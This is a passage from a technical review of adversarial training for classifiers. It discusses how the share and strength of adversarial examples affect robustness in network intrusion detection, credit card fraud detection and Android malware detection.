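where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The quantity φ̃ is positive and tends to be larger when there are many features for each training example or when the attacker has a larger budget. Since ε_tr reduces the numerator, stronger adversarial training always increases robust error in this setting.

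For r = 12, d = 1,000, n = 50, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker with ε_te = 4.5, the theorem only limits φ̃ to a range with a midpoint of about 3. At this midpoint, ordinary training gives a robust error of Φ(−2), or about 2%, while adversarial training with the attacker's budget gives Φ(−0.5), or about 31%.

This happens because adversarial training moves the two classes closer together, changing their values for the informative feature from 6 and −6 to 1.5 and −1.5. With 999 noise features and 50 examples, some combination of noise features separates the training examples by chance. When the informative feature separates the classes by less, the classifier relies more on this noise, which is useless for new inputs.

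The researchers found the same effect in neural networks. On small subsets of CIFAR10, adversarial training increased the error under an attack that blacks out a 2 × 2 patch of the image. They also trained a network to tell water birds from land birds, with an attacker who could brighten or darken the bird. Adversarial training made the network less robust with fewer than 200 training images and more robust with more. When the attacker blurred the bird as if it were moving, adversarial training hurt with 20 images but helped with 50.

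Unlike the usual small perturbations of every pixel, these attacks are visible and remove information about the object itself, so the result may not apply to small perturbations. The result could matter more for tables, where an attacker may directly change the few fields that mark a row as malicious. A large security data set can also have very few rows of some kinds. Clarysse and colleagues perturbed every training example, so their experiments do not show whether a smaller adversarial share would have avoided the harm.

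### Intrusion detection with 30% to 90% adversarial rows

Debicha, Debatty and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, varied the share of adversarial examples using NSL-KDD, a standard collection of network records. They used about 100,800 rows for training and 25,200 for testing. Each row has 41 fields and is either normal or an attack. Their detector was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units.

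Without adversarial training, the detector was 99.6% accurate on clean rows. At the largest budgets tested, FGSM lowered its accuracy to 14.1% and PGD to 8.9%. Debicha and colleagues then trained the detector on mixtures in which 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the rows were PGD examples. For each share, they varied the perturbation budget of these examples and tested every detector against PGD at a range of budgets.

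Adversarial training generally made the detector more robust, though strong attacks still lowered its accuracy considerably. Larger perturbations in training helped up to a point. A higher share of adversarial examples helped consistently only when the perturbation budget in training was 0.7, and Debicha and colleagues conclude that the share has no direct link to robustness. Adversarial training slightly lowered accuracy on clean data.

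They suggest that dropout is the reason. Dropout switches off random units during training, which limits overfitting. They argue that once the detector has seen enough adversarial rows, further rows with similar information change little. This is plausible, since even the lowest share provided at least 30,000 adversarial rows, but they did not test a detector without dropout.

The threshold argument may also explain this result. If the threshold for this detector lies somewhere between 0% and 30%, all four mixtures are above it, and the detector would have gained most of its robustness at a share below the lowest one tested. However, a budget of 0.7 is large, because the researchers scaled each field to a standard deviation of 1, so PGD can move every field by 0.7 standard deviations. Resisting such large changes may reduce clean accuracy more, which would raise the threshold and make a higher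 share useful. Testing shares such as 1%, 5% and 10% would show whether the threshold explanation is right.

The conclusion is narrow because Debicha and colleagues computed all adversarial examples on one network design and ran only white-box tests, so they did not measure robustness to transferred examples. They also describe no rules to keep the altered rows feasible. The conclusion is still useful to a defender, since going from 30% to 90% adversarial rows means making three times as many examples from the same data, usually for no clear benefit.

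### Fraud detection with a much smaller share

Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) tested a much lower share in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, a study of credit card fraud. They used about 34 million online card payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. Their classifier was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each tree is trained to correct the errors of those before it.

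A fraudster can change the amount, time and apparent location of a payment, or use another stolen card. But the classifier also uses about 250 fields that the company computes from the payment history, such as the number of payments with the same card in the last 24 hours. Melo and colleagues therefore let the attack change only the original fields and then updated the computed ones. If a card's payments in the last hour add up to 1,200 and the attacker lowers the current payment from 100 to 50, the sum becomes 1,150. Some computed fields would take too long to update exactly, so the researchers estimated them and removed those they could not estimate well.

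They also replaced the usual ε with a limit on the total cost to the fraudster, on a scale from 0 to 100. The costs came partly from interviews with fraud experts.

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of payment | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

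In each round of training, Melo and colleagues attacked a fraction of the fraudulent payments, replaced the original rows with the altered ones and continued training. They then attacked all the fraudulent payments in the validation data to measure the classifier's robustness. The larger of two fractions improved robustness faster in the early rounds, but both led to similar robustness by the end. The larger fraction also lowered performance on clean data more.

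The remaining experiments used a 5% share of adversarial examples. In the best round with this setting, performance on clean validation data was only about 1% lower than before adversarial training. Performance here means how well the classifier ranks fraudulent payments above legitimate ones while wrongly flagging at most 1% of legitimate payments.

The 5% refers only to fraudulent payments. These are 1.2% of the data, so the attacked rows make up 0.06% of all training rows in any one round. By the usual definition of the adversarial share, this is hundreds of times smaller than the lowest share that Debicha and colleagues tested. The first ten of the 20 weeks of data were used for training, so if fraud was spread evenly over the 20 weeks, this is still about 10,000 altered payments. The share within a class is more useful when attackers have reason to alter only that class.

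On later payments kept for testing, adversarial training prevented a performance loss of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under the most aggressive attacks, the original classifier did no better than guessing. Adversarial training lowered performance on clean test data by 4–7%, a larger drop than on the validation data, and the classifiers trained on the strongest attacks lost the most.

Training on stronger attacks did not always make a classifier more robust. A classifier trained with a cost limit of 65 was about as robust as one trained with a limit of 82, partly because both limits allow the same kinds of change. A limit of 30 rules out changing the card, and the classifier trained with it was more robust against cheap attacks. As in the botnet and malware experiments of Dyrmishi and colleagues, the kinds of change in the training examples mattered as well as their number.

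This is good evidence that a small share can be enough, because the data set is large and the altered payments are closer to feasible than in most tabular studies. However, the evidence comes from a single private data set, and the attacks always used the scores of the classifier under attack. Decision trees also learn differently from neural networks, so 5% might not be enough for a network.

### Strength instead of share in Android malware

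In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) varied the strength of the adversarial examples but kept their share fixed. Their system won a 2025 competition on detecting Android malware. The training set has 75,000 apps, 90% of them harmless, and nearly 1.5 million binary DREBIN-style features.

They adapted free adversarial training to such features. The algorithm trains the network on each batch m times in a row and updates the perturbation each time. The perturbation can change at most k features, and some features can only be added, because removing them could break the app. Since the algorithm carries the perturbation over between batches, nearly all the training data are adversarial. Raising m does not lengthen training, because the network makes proportionally fewer passes through the data. With ten epochs and m = 10, it makes one pass and trains on each batch ten times.

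In most settings, the networks recognised unaltered apps about as well as an ordinarily trained network did. But with k = 75 or 100 and m = 10, detection of unaltered malware fell below 50% in some cases. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues think such aggressive perturbations produce unrealistic apps that prevent the network from learning properly.

The table shows how much adversarial training increased the detection rate for altered malware, relative to ordinary training. In the second and third columns, training changes the features with the largest gradients. In the last column, it changes random features, with k = 100 and m = 10.

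| Features the attacker can change | Best setting | Increase | Increase with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | k = 75, m = 2 | 247% | 186% |
| 50 | k = 25, m = 10 | 179% | 133% |
| 100 | k = 75, m = 1 | 192% | 185% |

A 247% increase means the network detected about three and a half times as much altered malware. The best settings combined a high k with a low m, or the reverse. Random feature changes worked well only at the strongest setting, probably because each change does less harm on average. The right strength therefore depends on how the attack picks features, so a defender cannot simply copy a value of k from another study.

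These networks correctly passed more than 98% of harmless apps, so their false alarm rate was below 2%. The competition allowed at most 1%, but the researchers relaxed this limit for the comparison, and some of the settings might not have met it.

The winning system used a network trained with k = 100 and m = 10, with features chosen by gradient. The researchers trained this network with softened labels, which mix the correct label with a random forest's score, and combined it with a second network trained with k = 75 and m = 2. The combined system kept false alarms below 1% and had the highest detection rate for unaltered malware in the competition. Strong perturbations can therefore be useful if other parts of the system compensate for the harm they do.

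### Dividing the share among several source models

Debicha et al., Melo et al. and Pulido-Cortázar et al. all made the adversarial examples for each classifier using that classifier or a model of the same design. None of them varied the number of source models, so their results do not show how large the share of adversarial examples should be in ensemble adversarial training, where that share is split among several source models.

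The threshold argument suggests that the number of sources could matter a great deal. Suppose that resisting the examples from one source model costs 2 points of clean accuracy and prevents errors on 40% of that model's examples, as in the choice between A and B. Suppose also that resisting one source does not help against the others. If half of the training data are adversarial and n sources divide them equally, resisting one source lowers the total error when

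$$0.40 \times \frac{0.5}{n} > 0.02 \times 0.5$$

This condition holds for up to 19 sources. If only 10% of the data are adversarial, it becomes 0.40 × 0.1/n > 0.02 × 0.9, which holds for at most two sources. So a share large enough for one source model may be too small for four.

The assumption that each source needs separate protection is too pessimistic for real models, because in the PubDef experiments some protection carried over from one type of source model to another. But adversarial examples had half the weight in PubDef's loss, so those experiments do not show what would happen with a small share of adversarial examples and many sources.

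To test whether the best share of adversarial examples depends on the number of source models, researchers could train the same detector with, say, 5%, 20% and 50% adversarial examples from one, two and four static source models. Each example would need to keep the same weight in the loss, and the test examples would have to come from a held-out model. If the best share rises with the number of sources, the low shares that worked for fraud detection would be a poor guide for ensemble adversarial training.
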